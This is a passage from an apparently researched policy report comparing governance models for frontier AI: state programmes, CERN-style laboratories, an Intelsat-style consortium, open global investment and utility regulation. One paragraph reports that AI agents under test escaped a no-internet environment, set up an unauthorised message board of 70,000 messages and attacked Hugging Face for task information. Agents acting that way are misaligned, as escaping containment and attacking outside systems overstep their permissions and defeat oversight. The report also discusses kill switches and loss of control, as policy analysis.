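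Rendall and his colleagues see three dangers in a race: the United States might lose it, it might start a war, or people might lose control of the AI. War is a danger partly because governments cannot count AI capability the way they count missiles, so two rivals could each expect to win a fight. A government might also fear that its rival's AI would soon be able to find its submarines or shoot down its missiles. The political scientist James Fearon, whom they cite, thinks countermeasures could defeat such attempts. They answer that in a crisis the fear alone could make a government strike first.

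### Public release and escape

Nuclear-armed governments try to keep every warhead in military custody. The American military calls this "surety", meaning that weapons are safe, secure and under control. AI companies, by contrast, make money by giving as many people as possible access to their models. Gibbons quotes a 2026 Foreign Affairs article arguing that nuclear weapons offer "no comparable analog" to the public release of a general capability that users can improve.

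Minval Politika's *Foreign Affairs*, a Russian translation of that article, adds two objections: inspectors can track nuclear material much more easily than the components of AI, and controls on nuclear weapons worked less well than their admirers suggest. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their programmes under American pressure, and Sweden and Switzerland gave up theirs because of the cost, but India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea still built bombs.

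Supporters of state control can reply that releasing a model is a choice that a government could forbid, and that a model kept in a guarded building would be much more like a warhead. Companies already hold some models back. Gibbons mentions that Anthropic at first shared Claude Mythos 5 only with trusted users, who could then repair weaknesses in their software.

This is a fair answer for a single dangerous model, but a general ban on release would be expensive, because taxpayers would have to replace the money customers now pay towards AI's development. Congress also could not easily divide AI the way it separated reactors from bombs in 1954, because the same model can write one company's software and find flaws in somebody else's.

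Guarding a model from outsiders also does not protect against what the model itself might do, a danger that warheads do not pose. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, in an environment that should have had no internet access. The agents set up an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, then escaped and attacked the company Hugging Face to get information that would help with their task. Gibbons cites the incident to argue that surety is harder to achieve for AI than for nuclear weapons.

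A government laboratory might impose stricter tests. But fences and security clearances keep unauthorised people out, and would do little about an AI system already inside.

### The threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, treats AI as a matter of national security but still argues against a Manhattan Project for it. The argument runs as follows:

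1. A country that alone controlled superintelligence could dominate the others, and one that lost control of it could endanger everybody. Rivals would see both outcomes as threats to their survival.
2. They would therefore act before the project succeeded. They could begin with espionage and cyberattacks on the training of models, and attack data centres physically if that failed.
3. These attacks would be feasible because the data centres are large and hard to hide.
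4. Governments can foresee all this, so a bid for dominance is unlikely to pay.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this situation "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think it could keep the peace if each side understood it.

A defender of a state programme could correctly point out that private data centres are just as easy to find, and that rivals would react to the bid for dominance whoever owned the machines. But a government that announces a race to AGI makes its intentions much clearer than a company selling subscriptions.

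Deterrence of this kind also requires rivals to know how close a project is to success. Rendall and his colleagues emphasise that tests of AI capability are imprecise, so a rival could easily attack too early or wait too long.

Nuclear history only partly supports the idea that a rival would bomb an American AI programme. The Soviet Union responded to the American atomic monopoly mainly by spying and building its own bomb. As the Foreign Affairs article mentions, Israeli air strikes destroyed nuclear programmes in Iraq and Syria, but neither country could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Bombing an American data centre would be far more dangerous. Theft and covert cyberattacks therefore seem much more likely than air strikes, and both are reasons to improve security whoever owns the programme.

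### What state money would add

The Manhattan Project cost $1.89 billion from 1942 to 1945. American output over those four years came to about $822 billion. In 2026 it will be roughly $32 trillion, and Tom's Hardware reported that after their first-quarter results Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion during the year. As shares of output:

- Manhattan Project, average for 1942–45: 1.89 ÷ 822 = 0.23 percent
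- Four companies, 2026: 725 ÷ 32,000 = 2.3 percent

The companies' share is about ten times as large. It is still almost six times the project's share in its most expensive year, which Deborah Stine of the Congressional Research Service put at 0.4 percent.

The two totals cover somewhat different spending. The companies' figure includes spending abroad and on things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, but leaves out most salaries. The Manhattan Project's total includes the cost of running its plants. Even if only half of the $725 billion went to AI, the share would still be about five times the wartime average.

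The Manhattan Project's average share of national output would equal $74 billion a year today, and its peak share $128 billion. A federal programme on that scale would add only 10 to 18 percent to what the four companies plan to invest. Replacing all of their investment would cost taxpayers an amount equal to most of the country's defence spending.

The amount of money needed is therefore a weak reason for a state programme. In 1942 no company would have built Hanford on its own, because only a government wanted plutonium. Today public money would matter most for work that brings in few customers, such as protecting models against foreign intelligence services and testing them for dangerous abilities. The multiyear contracts that the commission recommended in 2024 would give companies a guaranteed buyer. The DX rating it also recommended would cost the government little, but it would change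 who got chips first without increasing the supply.

Public funding could in principle make AI development easier to stop. The historian Adam Tooze blames the present race on private greed and risky finance. In *Against historic normalization* (2026), he repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a massive stock market crash. Winding down AI development probably would, because so many investors now depend on its growth.

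A government would gain this freedom only if its money replaced private investment. If it only added to that investment, as the commission proposed, the companies would have another large customer and their investors would have as much to lose as before.

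## Proposals to treat AI as a shared science project

Other proposals would have several governments pay for AI research together, as European governments do for particle physics. Supporters often call this a "CERN for AI", but they use the name for at least three different institutions:

- a computing facility that researchers in many countries share
- a joint laboratory that studies how to make AI safe
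- a single international project that builds the most capable AI systems

A shared computing facility would hardly affect the frontier developers. A safety laboratory would need access to their models, and a single project would take over much of their most advanced work.

### A joint laboratory for safety research

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) proposed an early version of the safety laboratory in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. They worked at universities and AI companies, including Google DeepMind and OpenAI. One of the paper's four possible institutions, the AI Safety Project, was modelled on CERN and ITER. It would bring together leading researchers and give them engineers, a great deal of computing power and access to advanced models. They would look for dangerous abilities in the models and develop better ways to train, test and monitor them. Companies and governments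 acting alone may do too little of this work because everyone benefits from it, whether or not they paid for it.

Ho and colleagues expected the American and British governments to start the project with AI companies and civil society groups, and other countries to join later. Unlike CERN, it would not have to be an organisation of governments. The proposal included no budget or voting rule. The project would publish its safety findings for use anywhere. Member states could jointly own its commercially valuable inventions or license them cheaply, which would give countries a reason to join.

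Ho and colleagues themselves had doubts about the idea. Safety researchers may work best close to the people who build the models, and a separate laboratory could draw them away from the companies. Researchers could hold posts in both places to avoid this. But the project could do much less without access to the companies' models, and it is hard to see why a company would let outsiders examine its most valuable property.

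### A European laboratory with its own computers

*Building CERN for AI*, a blueprint published in early 2025 by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes a public laboratory for trustworthy general-purpose AI. The think tank had complained in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* that earlier proposals focused narrowly on using AI in science and universities.

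The laboratory would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. Its budget is mainly that of a shared computing facility, but its own staff would also use the computers to build large models. The EU, member governments and companies would fund it, and it would later also earn money from licences and from renting out spare computers.

Spread evenly, that is about €10 billion to €12 billion a year, or eight to nine times what CERN's members pay. It is less than 2 percent of the $725 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest in 2026. The Centre for Future Generations pointed out that the Chinese company DeepSeek had recently done well with relatively little money. DeepSeek's example is a fair reason to think a smaller laboratory could do useful research, but weaker evidence that it could keep up for long.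 The Centre expects AI chips to last about four years, so governments would soon have to pay for new ones.

The laboratory's founding members would be the countries of the EU and the European Economic Area, together with Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Their governments would sit on the board and control strategy, with advice from two independent panels of experts. Companies could advise but would have no control, and the laboratory's managers would run its daily work.

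Major decisions, such as whether to admit more countries, could need a large majority twice, once among all full members and once among the founders. The Centre leaves the exact threshold open. Suppose it were two-thirds, all 33 founding countries joined, and 12 others followed:

- All members: 30 of 45 votes needed.
- Founders: 22 of 33 votes needed.

If the 12 newcomers and 18 founders voted for a proposal, it would reach the required 30 votes but still fail, because it would also need the support of 22 founders. At CERN, by contrast, a new member's vote counts as much as a founder's.

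The Centre thinks a treaty organisation like CERN would take too long to set up. It prefers a joint undertaking, a type of partnership under EU law that can include companies. The EU already has one for supercomputers, EuroHPC, which started work ten months after the EU proposed it. But EuroHPC then struggled to hire specialists, and had only 36 staff when auditors examined its 2023 accounts.

Access to the laboratory's models would depend on how dangerous they were. Anyone could download the safest models, and selected companies could get copies of riskier ones under licence. The laboratory would keep the most dangerous models on its own computers and let customers use them remotely.

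### A single international project

The most ambitious design is in Miles Brundage's late 2024 essay *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. Brundage used to lead policy research at OpenAI and was one of Ho's co-authors. He also commented on the Centre's blueprint, so the three proposals come from a fairly small circle of people.

He suggests that a growing group of companies and countries should merge their most advanced AI work in four overlapping steps:

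1. They design and build highly secure chips and data centres.
2. They do safety research together, test one another's models, and agree on how to make AI more capable without losing control of it.
3. They combine computing power, engineers and trade secrets to build AI well beyond human ability.
4. They spread the benefits around the world, often by giving people access to weaker versions.

Security comes first because thieves could otherwise take whatever the group built. The companies would then merge because the best security engineer and the best safety researcher now each help only one company, which may not be the one with the most capable model. A single project far ahead of everyone else could also slow down when it met a safety problem without being overtaken. It could not do so if a capable outsider stayed close behind, and Brundage accepts that outsiders would limit how long the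 project could wait.

Brundage thinks the United States would ideally lead from the start. He wants its closest intelligence partners (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) to join early, along with Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which are essential to making chips. He also wants a partnership with the EU, and thinks the group cannot put off the question of China for long.

Members could commit their resources in stages. One company might contribute 1 percent of its computing power, a second might match it, and the first might then raise its share to 3 percent. Members could also sign promises that take effect only when enough others have signed.

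Brundage thinks riskier decisions should need approval from more people, but he gives no fixed voting rule and no budget. A country with a secret AI project might vote for delay to catch up, so he suggests leaving some decisions to randomly chosen people with no stake in a rival project. People everywhere would get some access to the strongest AI, perhaps with limits on how much they could use it. How companies would make money from it remains open.

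He concedes that all this is "a lot like the Baruch Plan", the failed American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under an international authority. He sees two differences. AI began in companies rather than in an army, and its supply chain is unusually concentrated, since a single Dutch company, ASML, makes a machine that the most advanced chip factories need. Small reciprocal steps might also help with the problem that sank the Baruch Plan, which was that neither government would go first. But they would help less if a country could hide its best work while contributing a little computing power.

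Brundage chose the comparison with CERN partly to help bring about the institution he wants. He says he is "a big believer in the importance of framing", and thinks AI may turn out differently from nuclear weapons if it starts on a better footing.

### What Europe has done under the name

The European Commission's project is much smaller. The Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE) is a virtual institute that links existing laboratories instead of building a new one. *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* (2025), a notice on EURAXESS, the Commission's website for researchers, presents RAISE as a future "CERN for AI".

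The European Commission launched a pilot version of RAISE in Copenhagen on 3 November 2025. Its press release, *Commission launches ‘Resource for AI Science in Europe’* (2025), mentions better cancer treatment among the aims, so RAISE, like the American Genesis Mission, is partly a programme for using AI in other sciences. One call for proposals is for a network of materials science laboratories. Another, CORDIS's *Apply AI*, is for a consortium of leading European institutes to research AI itself.

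The EU's research programme is paying €107 million for the RAISE pilot and setting aside €600 million for access to AI "gigafactories", according to CEPIS's *EU Launches €107 Million RAISE Pilot to Boost AI-Driven Scientific Research*. The €107 million is less than 0.5% of the Centre's lowest cost estimate for its laboratory. RAISE was still in its pilot phase on 31 August 2026, when ERA Portal Austria's *Call for experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board is closing soon* (2026) reported that the Commission was recruiting scientists to advise it.

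The gigafactories are large AI data centres, and nobody has started building one. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen compared the plan to CERN when she announced it in February 2025. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) describes a quite different arrangement, in which consortia will build and operate the data centres, while EuroHPC and some governments buy computing time from them. The Spanish bid, for example, brings together the national and Catalan governments, a bank, a builder, a telephone company and an AI firm.

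CERN's member governments own its accelerators through the organisation, but in this plan governments are mostly customers. The plan is closer to what the National Science Foundation did in 1995, when it stopped paying for its own network and helped universities buy service from companies.

Most of the money is also private. The Commission hopes for at least €20 billion from investors and up to €10 billion from the EU and national governments. Antena 3's *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI* reports that there would be three larger sites and four smaller ones, that national governments must at least match the EU's contribution, and that 18 of the 27 had made pledges. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* puts the EU's maximum contribution at €1 billion or €500 million a site, depending on the category. Together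 the figures show how much public money is still missing:

- EU money promised: (3 × €1 billion) + (4 × €0.5 billion) = €5 billion
- EU money available now: about €1 billion
- National pledges: about €3 billion

The other €4 billion from the EU depends on its budget for 2028 to 2034, which governments have not yet agreed. Fakti's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* adds that the public share covers only the chips, so investors would have to pay for buildings, staff and electricity. Participants in the bidding also doubt that enough companies want to rent the computers. The rules reserve half the capacity for training models, but industry experts estimate that training makes up only about 30 percent of demand. These are the views of companies that would gain from more generous terms, but the uncertain EU funding is a real risk for them.

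The Commission extended its original bid deadline of 12 November 2026. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), updated on 5 November, lists new deadlines of 3 December 2026 and 4 February 2027, while El Derecho gives 30 December for the category in which Spain is bidding. The Commission had planned to choose the winners early in 2027 and start construction that year, but the choice may come later if the February deadline is correct. RAISE's researchers cannot yet spend their €600 million on gigafactories.

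The three proposals and the gigafactories answer the six questions as follows:

| Question | AI Safety Project (Ho and colleagues) | European laboratory (Centre for Future Generations) | Single project (Brundage) | EU gigafactories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns it? | Not settled | A joint undertaking under EU law | Not settled | Consortia of companies and public bodies |
| Who pays? | Not settled | The EU, governments and companies | Member companies and governments | Investors, with public money for about a third |
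| Who decides? | Not settled | A board of governments, and managers for daily work | Not settled, but more people for riskier steps | The consortia, within their contracts |
| Who checks the deciders? | Not settled | Member governments and two expert panels | Outside testers, whistleblowers and the public | EuroHPC and governments, as customers |
| Who may know how it works? | Anyone, for safety findings | Anyone, for less sensitive work | Members, with some secrets divided among them | The consortia and their suppliers |
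| Who gets the benefits? | Everyone, through safer AI | European companies and researchers first | Everyone, with limits on the strongest AI | Users of the computers, and investors |

### Whether AI meets CERN's founding conditions

CERN's founders chose research that they could publish and that had little military or commercial value, which is why they left out reactors.

RAISE comes closest to these conditions. A laboratory that uses AI to study new materials can usually publish its findings, and no government has to give up a national programme to take part. But RAISE avoids the conflict partly because it is small and leaves the most capable models to others.

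Safety research seems to be the part of AI that governments could most easily share, as accelerators were in nuclear physics. A better method for testing models remains just as useful when others copy it. But safety research is harder to separate from commercial and military work than accelerators were. Physicists could build an accelerator without a reactor, whereas safety researchers need the same models that companies sell and armed forces use. Publishing a detailed account of how to make a model help with a weapon would also be dangerous.

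The Centre's laboratory is meant to strengthen Europe's economy from its first day, license its inventions, and work closely with companies. Commercial aims like these usually lead governments to favour projects that help their own industries. The Centre expects this, so it wants to keep governments out of decisions about individual programmes. It also wants to spread research and data centres over many countries so that more of them benefit. ITER's members divided up the manufacturing for much the same reason, and the result was expensive.

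Chatham House, a British policy institute, describes the appeal of CERN as "depoliticized cooperation". The Centre does not think this is possible with AI. It wants politicians on the board because they would be more likely to use their influence in secret if the laboratory only looked neutral.

Brundage's project meets neither condition, because it would hold the most valuable commercial technology in the world and would have to keep some of its methods secret. He defines the project as civilian but calls military use one of the hardest parts. He also wonders whether it should develop defensive weapons, which every government would want to know before joining.

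### Guarding models in an international laboratory

A physicist can take CERN's data home but cannot take the accelerator. A researcher who copies an AI model's weights has taken the machine itself. Ho and colleagues list three ways in which a model could leave a joint laboratory:

- Someone copies the weights.
- Someone sends the model many questions and trains an imitation on the answers.
- Someone learns enough about its design and training to build another.

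Each researcher who needs access creates another opportunity, and an international laboratory would employ citizens of rival states, whose governments could pressure them.

One answer is to restrict membership, as Ho and colleagues suggest for the safety laboratory. The Centre would have full members, who pay more and can vote and work on sensitive projects, and partial members, who can join only less sensitive ones. It could suspend or expel a country that passed on technology without permission. Such limits would reduce the risk from openly hostile governments, but they rely on knowing whom to trust. Klaus Fuchs, who gave the Soviet Union some of the Manhattan Project's most important secrets, came to Los Alamos with the British team.

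The Centre would also have a central team handle any work with military uses, while networks of universities across Europe could do ordinary research. Its plan for releasing models weakens the protection this separation provides, because some companies would receive copies of weights too dangerous for the public, and a thief could steal them from whichever company had the worst security.

Ho and colleagues propose matching each researcher's access to the task. Researchers can often test a model for dangerous behaviour remotely, without seeing the weights. Those studying how its internal calculations produce an answer need the weights but may be able to use an older model. This seems the most practical option for a safety laboratory, although researchers using older models could miss a problem that appears only in the newest ones.

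Brundage wants much stronger security because his project would itself have the most capable models. He observes that current AI data centres are either large and insecure or small and secure. He aims for the highest of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. Removing a model's weights should be possible only through a visible series of decisions involving many people, and an agency such as America's National Security Agency might regularly try to break in to test the project's defences. He admits that a project so close to an intelligence agency could appear to belong to it, which would do little to reassure China.

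Brundage also suggests dividing the methods for building AI among different groups, so that one spy or defector could reveal only some of them. General Groves also divided the Manhattan Project this way, and Soviet spies still learned a great deal. In an international project, members who cannot see all the work may also suspect that someone is using it against them. Brundage would try the division on a small scale first and give it up if it destroyed trust. Without it, the project would depend on having far more computing power than anyone who stole its methods.

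### The case for an inspection agency instead

Some people who fear a catastrophe from AI think that a "CERN for AI" would distract governments from controlling AI companies. They think governments would probably build a new laboratory that tries to catch up with the leading companies but stays a few generations behind, which would add another developer without restraining the others. They also think more research would not help much, because the main obstacle is a lack of political will and enforcement.

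Some advocates want a treaty that limits dangerous AI, followed by an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that checks whether countries and companies comply. They argue that governments often agree on a rule before they build the body that enforces it. Governments did so for the ozone layer, where a general convention came before detailed controls. The IAEA itself doesn't fit this pattern, because it began work in 1957 and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons opened for signature in 1968.

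The objection is persuasive against a laboratory whose supporters promise safety but mainly want European companies to catch up. It is weaker against a safety laboratory, since somebody has to develop the reliable tests that inspectors would need. The four institutions that Ho and colleagues describe include both a safety laboratory and an inspection agency. They also suggest that a joint project could give countries access to advanced AI if they accepted inspection, which would give them a reason to sign the treaty. An inspection agency would also face serious obstacles, and Ho and colleagues note that negotiators failed to agree on a way to verify the ban on biological weapons.

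One advocate of the inspection agency would support a joint project only if the leading companies paused their separate work and Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI all joined. This is close to what Brundage proposes, with the pause made explicit. The advocate does not expect it to happen, because merging companies whose leaders compete so fiercely would be much harder than creating a new agency.

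## Proposals to treat AI as commercial infrastructure

Merging the leading AI companies would be easier if their owners stood to profit from it. Frontier developers already sell AI to businesses and households, so proposals that treat it as commercial infrastructure can keep private investors and paying customers. The proposals differ over who should own the business:

- Several governments could own it together through a treaty and share the profits.
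- Private shareholders from all over the world could own it, under the laws of the country where it is based.
- The present owners could keep it but accept the duties of a public utility, or give the public some of their shares.

### A consortium modelled on Intelsat

William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar make the case for a treaty consortium in Forethought's report on Intelsat. They argue that if governments want a joint project to build AGI, Intelsat shows how to set one up quickly on terms the United States would accept. They do not claim that governments should build AGI together, or that Intelsat is a clearly better model than CERN or the Manhattan Project.

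The agreements of August 1964 came only two years after the American satellite law of August 1962. MacAskill and Hadshar attribute this speed to the US government's hurry, the small number of negotiating parties, and interim terms that let the parties postpone their worst disagreements. The United States controlled the early decisions, such as the choice of satellite, and promised to share more power later. It might accept the same arrangement for AGI, but probably not if it expected its lead to grow.

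MacAskill and Hadshar admit that AGI differs from satellites in four ways, one of which is the amount of money involved. They put the satellite communications market at about $23 billion and the AI market at over $600 billion, and AGI could by definition do every kind of paid work. They think this could make agreement easier, because even a small share would be worth a great deal. It would also give each member a stronger motive to break the agreement and keep everything.

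AGI would also matter more to armed forces than Intelsat did. They built secret satellite systems separate from Intelsat's, but the same AGI could answer customers' questions, plan a military campaign and break into an enemy's computers. American arms-export rules already made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from military systems. MacAskill and Hadshar therefore suggest giving full access only to a few close allies.

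The most serious difference between satellites and AI seems to be that the US government developed much of the early satellite technology and controlled the rockets, whereas companies own almost all the chips used to train AI. Congress created Comsat before anyone had a commercial satellite business to lose, but an AI consortium would have to hire, buy out or outlaw companies that already have customers.

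Finally, the United States depends more on its allies for AI than it did for satellites. Nobody can currently replace the chip-making machines of ASML in the Netherlands or the factories of TSMC in Taiwan. Allies would therefore have more bargaining power than Europe had in 1964 and might use it to hold out for better terms.

### MacAskill's design

MacAskill later worked out the details in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He presents the plan as unfinished and calls its specifics "almost certainly off-base".

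Nine countries would found the organisation. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to making chips. Taiwan could join only later, because MacAskill thinks China would be less likely to take part if Taiwan were a founder. The project would hire one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as those companies would otherwise attempt.

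MacAskill would divide the shares as follows:

- United States: 52 percent
- The eight other founders together: 15 percent
- Countries in good standing: 10 percent, half of it split equally between countries and half by population
- Later members, companies and individuals: 23 percent, sold in stages

He expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Founders would invest in proportion to their shares, so the United States would owe $520 billion. The other eight would owe a total of $150 billion, or about $19 billion each on average.

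Votes would be allocated by share, but only countries could vote. Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have on its own. Major decisions, such as when to release a model and which principles to train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine).

How much this restrains the United States depends on whether shares without votes count towards the total. Suppose companies and individuals bought the whole 23 percent:

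- If all shares count, the United States has 52 percent and needs another 14.7 from other countries.
- If only voting shares count, the United States has 52 ÷ 77 = 67.5 percent, which is more than two-thirds.

In the second case, the need for the founders' agreement would be the only check on the United States. MacAskill's draft treaty leaves out this condition and requires only two-thirds of the votes, so one country could make every decision. Intelsat's negotiators avoided this problem for fourteen important kinds of decision by requiring more votes than the largest member held.

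The project would need a monopoly so that it could slow down without anyone overtaking it. Forethought words the ban on outside work in three different ways:

- In the summary, members ban all frontier training runs outside the project.
- In the detailed proposals, they stop training frontier models for AI research and development outside it.
- In the draft treaty, they may train a model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations if the project approves and can check that the model will not be able to do much AI research by itself.

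A data centre with 100,000 chips, each doing 500 trillion useful operations a second, would reach the treaty's limit in about 230 days. The summary's version would end the main business of any frontier developer that did not win the contract. Under the treaty's version, that developer could continue with permission, so it would have less reason to oppose the plan.

Countries outside the project would be in good standing if they kept within the limit and did not attack members. They would get part of the profits, cheap access to some models, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would cut off AI-related trade with non-members that did not meet these conditions.

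Once the project had AGI, the United States might still seize it, since half of the data centres would be on US territory. MacAskill proposes kill switches that the leaders of all the founding countries could use. He would also encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, so that using them would require two-thirds of the founders to agree. He is not sure this encryption is technically feasible, and a kill switch would work only until the host government's engineers removed it.

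These safeguards are closer to those of the atomic authority proposed in 1946, which would have spread its plants across many countries for the same reason. They draw little on the example of communications satellites.

MacAskill thinks the United States might join to share costs, gain foreign researchers and get priority access to advanced chips. Allies could also threaten to withhold chip-making equipment or sell it to China. He admits such threats are far from what governments would do today, but expects them to act differently if they thought AGI was close. That is plausible, though a frightened American government might also decide it could not trust anyone else with the project.

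### Open global investment

Bostrom's model needs no treaty. One or more companies would develop AGI under the laws of their home country, probably the United States, and people and governments everywhere could buy shares. Investors can already buy shares in Alphabet and Meta, so the plan is partly a defence of existing arrangements against nationalisation.

In Bostrom's example, anyone could buy shares with one vote each. Only citizens of countries that accepted a framework for responsible AI could buy the shares with ten or a thousand votes, and the company could reserve the most powerful class for its founders and other key parties. The effect depends on how many shares of each class the company issues. Here is an invented case:

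| Votes per share | Shares issued | Part of the profits | Part of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 million | 90.8% | 32.1% |
| 10 | 90 million | 9.1% | 32.1% |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 0.1% | 35.7% |

Holders of the thousand-vote shares would receive a thousandth of the profits and more than a third of the votes. Bostrom would prefer both profits and votes to be widely spread, but the share classes would also let founders keep control while raising money from the public.

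The company would decide what to build, and the host government could forbid it. Bostrom calls this "a kind of dual veto", because nothing could go ahead unless both agreed. In a state programme, the government's agreement would be enough.

The double veto protects the public only while the company and the government remain independent. Albert Burleson took control of the American telephone network in 1918 and soon relied on the head of AT&T as an adviser. Bostrom expects AI to develop too fast for ordinary rule-making, so he suggests regular meetings between the company and senior officials, or even government representatives inside the company. This would help officials keep up but could make them less willing to use their veto.

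Investors would need to believe that the government would not take the company. Bostrom suggests laws and treaties against expropriation, data centres in several countries, and a more precise kill switch than MacAskill's. Several countries would each send regular signed messages to the data centres, which would run only while enough messages arrived. If nine countries took part and the data centres needed four messages, at least six governments would have to withhold theirs to stop the work.

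Bostrom compares his model with the three historical patterns. He thinks an AGI Manhattan Project would need huge public funding and concentrate power in the security agencies. A CERN for AGI would also need public money, and would be slow to set up and hard to protect from spies. An Intelsat for AGI is closer to his model because its members would earn a return, but it would still need a treaty and, in his view, would leave less room for private investors. MacAskill's design partly addresses the concern about private investors by selling shares to companies and individuals.

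He concedes that other countries might prefer a treaty organisation like Intelsat. It could seem more legitimate than a foreign company, and the American government would tax an American company's profits before foreign shareholders received anything. At the current federal rate of 21 percent, a company with $100 billion of taxable profit would owe $21 billion.

### Inequality under each plan

Bostrom also argues that open investment would be fairer to the world than an American state programme. His evidence is the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to almost 1, when one person has everything. The calculation has four steps:

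1. Line up everyone in the world from the smallest owner to the largest, and draw a curve showing how much the people up to each point own together. This is the Lorenz curve.
2. The Gini coefficient is 1 − 2B, where B is the area under the curve.
3. If a share *p* of the world's people own everything equally, the curve stays at zero until it reaches them, then rises in a straight line to 1. The area under it is a triangle, so B = *p*/2.
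4. The Gini coefficient is therefore 1 − *p*.

Measured by the Gini coefficient, worldwide shareholding is somewhat less unequal than an American state programme. If Americans, who are 4.2 percent of the world's population, owned such a programme equally and no one else had a stake, the coefficient would be about 0.96. Bostrom puts it at 0.89 for global wealth and estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for shares, because shares are more concentrated than other wealth. The richest 1 percent of Americans own 54 percent of listed shares but only about 35 percent of all wealth.

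A larger group of countries changes the result:

| Who owns the project equally | Share of world population | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| The United States | 4.2% | 0.96 |
| MacAskill's nine founders | About 9% | 0.91 |
| A coalition with 15 percent of the world's people | 15% | 0.85 |
| China | About 17% | 0.83 |

Any coalition with more than a tenth of the world's people would include more people than Bostrom's estimate for share ownership, so his argument works against an American programme but not a broad international one.

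The figure for China shows that the formula is a poor measure of fairness. A Chinese state programme would look fairer than worldwide shareholding only because the formula assumes that all Chinese citizens would have equal stakes and influence. MacAskill's founders would not have equal stakes either, since the United States alone would own 52 percent.

The formula also leaves out taxes and cheap products, which can help people who own no shares. Bostrom mentions taxes as a further advantage of his model, because governments would spend part of the profits on their citizens. On the other hand, his estimate covers shares of every kind, and founders, employees and early investors own much of the private AI companies. Votes would be even more concentrated if the company issued shares with a thousand votes each.

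### Objections to open investment

One critic objects that the plan would make founders and early investors immensely rich for work that the critic thinks made a catastrophe more likely. Bostrom replies that people invested under the existing rules and that society should not confiscate their gains afterwards. He prefers moral blame, though he would accept higher taxes, such as an extra 10 percentage points on gains above $1 trillion, as long as the total rate stayed well below 100 percent. This is a reasonable argument against punishing past investors, but it does less to address incentives, because a promise to protect enormous profits would encourage investors to keep funding dangerous work.

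Other critics doubt that governments would keep their promises to shareholders. They point out that China restricts foreign investment and that an American president might seize a company that had built AGI. Bostrom says this makes the plan less likely to happen but no less desirable, and that strong demand for American bonds shows that investors still trust the United States. Bonds are a poor comparison, because a government would gain far more by seizing AGI than by refusing to repay a loan. Bostrom himself calls such a company a tempting political target. In February 2026, the Defense Department threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act over a much smaller dispute.

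Critics also complain that the plan does nothing about misuse, loss of control over AI, or the possible need for a pause. Bostrom answers that ownership is only half of the arrangement and that governments would also regulate the companies. He accepts that a pause would need a different proposal. Selling AI shares to millions of people could make a pause harder, because they would have a financial reason to oppose it.

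Company insiders might also divert money or power to themselves. Bostrom replies that officials abuse their positions too, so critics would have to show that companies are worse. Neither side has good evidence on this for AI, and the answer may depend on who is in charge.

### Regulation as a public utility

A government could leave AI companies in private hands but control their prices, as American states have done with electricity since 1907. The usual justification is natural monopoly.

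AI has one feature of a natural monopoly. A company pays to train a model once, however many people use it, so the training cost per customer falls as the company gains customers. When two companies train similar models, each pays for much the same work.

No AI company has pulled away from the others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the lead in its capability index changed hands 17 times from February 2024 to June 2026, or about once every seven weeks. This is good evidence that no company has a settled monopoly.

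The index is weaker evidence about costs, because it measures how capable models are, not how cheaply a company can supply them. The 17 changes could also come from a handful of companies overtaking one another, and a market with so few sellers may still need some regulation. Competition can end, as it did in the telephone industry when Bell bought many of its rivals.

The supply of advanced chips and chip-making machines looks more like a monopoly than the supply of models does, but an American commission could not easily set the prices of a Dutch or Taiwanese company.

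Price regulation would be hard to apply to AI. At the recent rate, the leading model would change about seven times during the twelve-month test year that a commission uses to set prices. Commissions also tend to allow too high a return on capital. If they allowed one percentage point too much on the $725 billion that four technology companies planned to invest in 2026, customers would pay an extra $7.25 billion a year.

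A legislature could make AI companies common carriers, which must serve everyone, without controlling their prices. That duty might stop a company from cutting off a smaller rival that built its product on the company's model. But AI companies also turn customers away for safety reasons. Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos 5 only to trusted users, and it refused to let the Defense Department use its models for certain purposes. A strict duty to serve everyone would forbid both, so the law would need to list acceptable refusals.

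Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues against state control of AI. He has long blamed governments for the Bell monopoly, and thinks that treating a young industry as a monopoly helps to turn it into one. Telephone history partly supports him, because AT&T accepted regulation while it was buying up competitors, and in 1921 Congress exempted telephone mergers from antitrust review. His argument is stronger against price control and exclusive territories than against safety tests or incident reports, which need not protect any company from competition, although large companies may find it easier to afford compliance.

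### A public stake or a public company

Owning some of an AI company's shares would give the public part of its profits without any price regulation. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a public stake, and OpenAI has reportedly offered one of 5 percent. This would be small compared with the tax that the government already collects. Suppose a company makes a taxable profit of $100, pays federal tax at 21 percent, and distributes the rest to shareholders:

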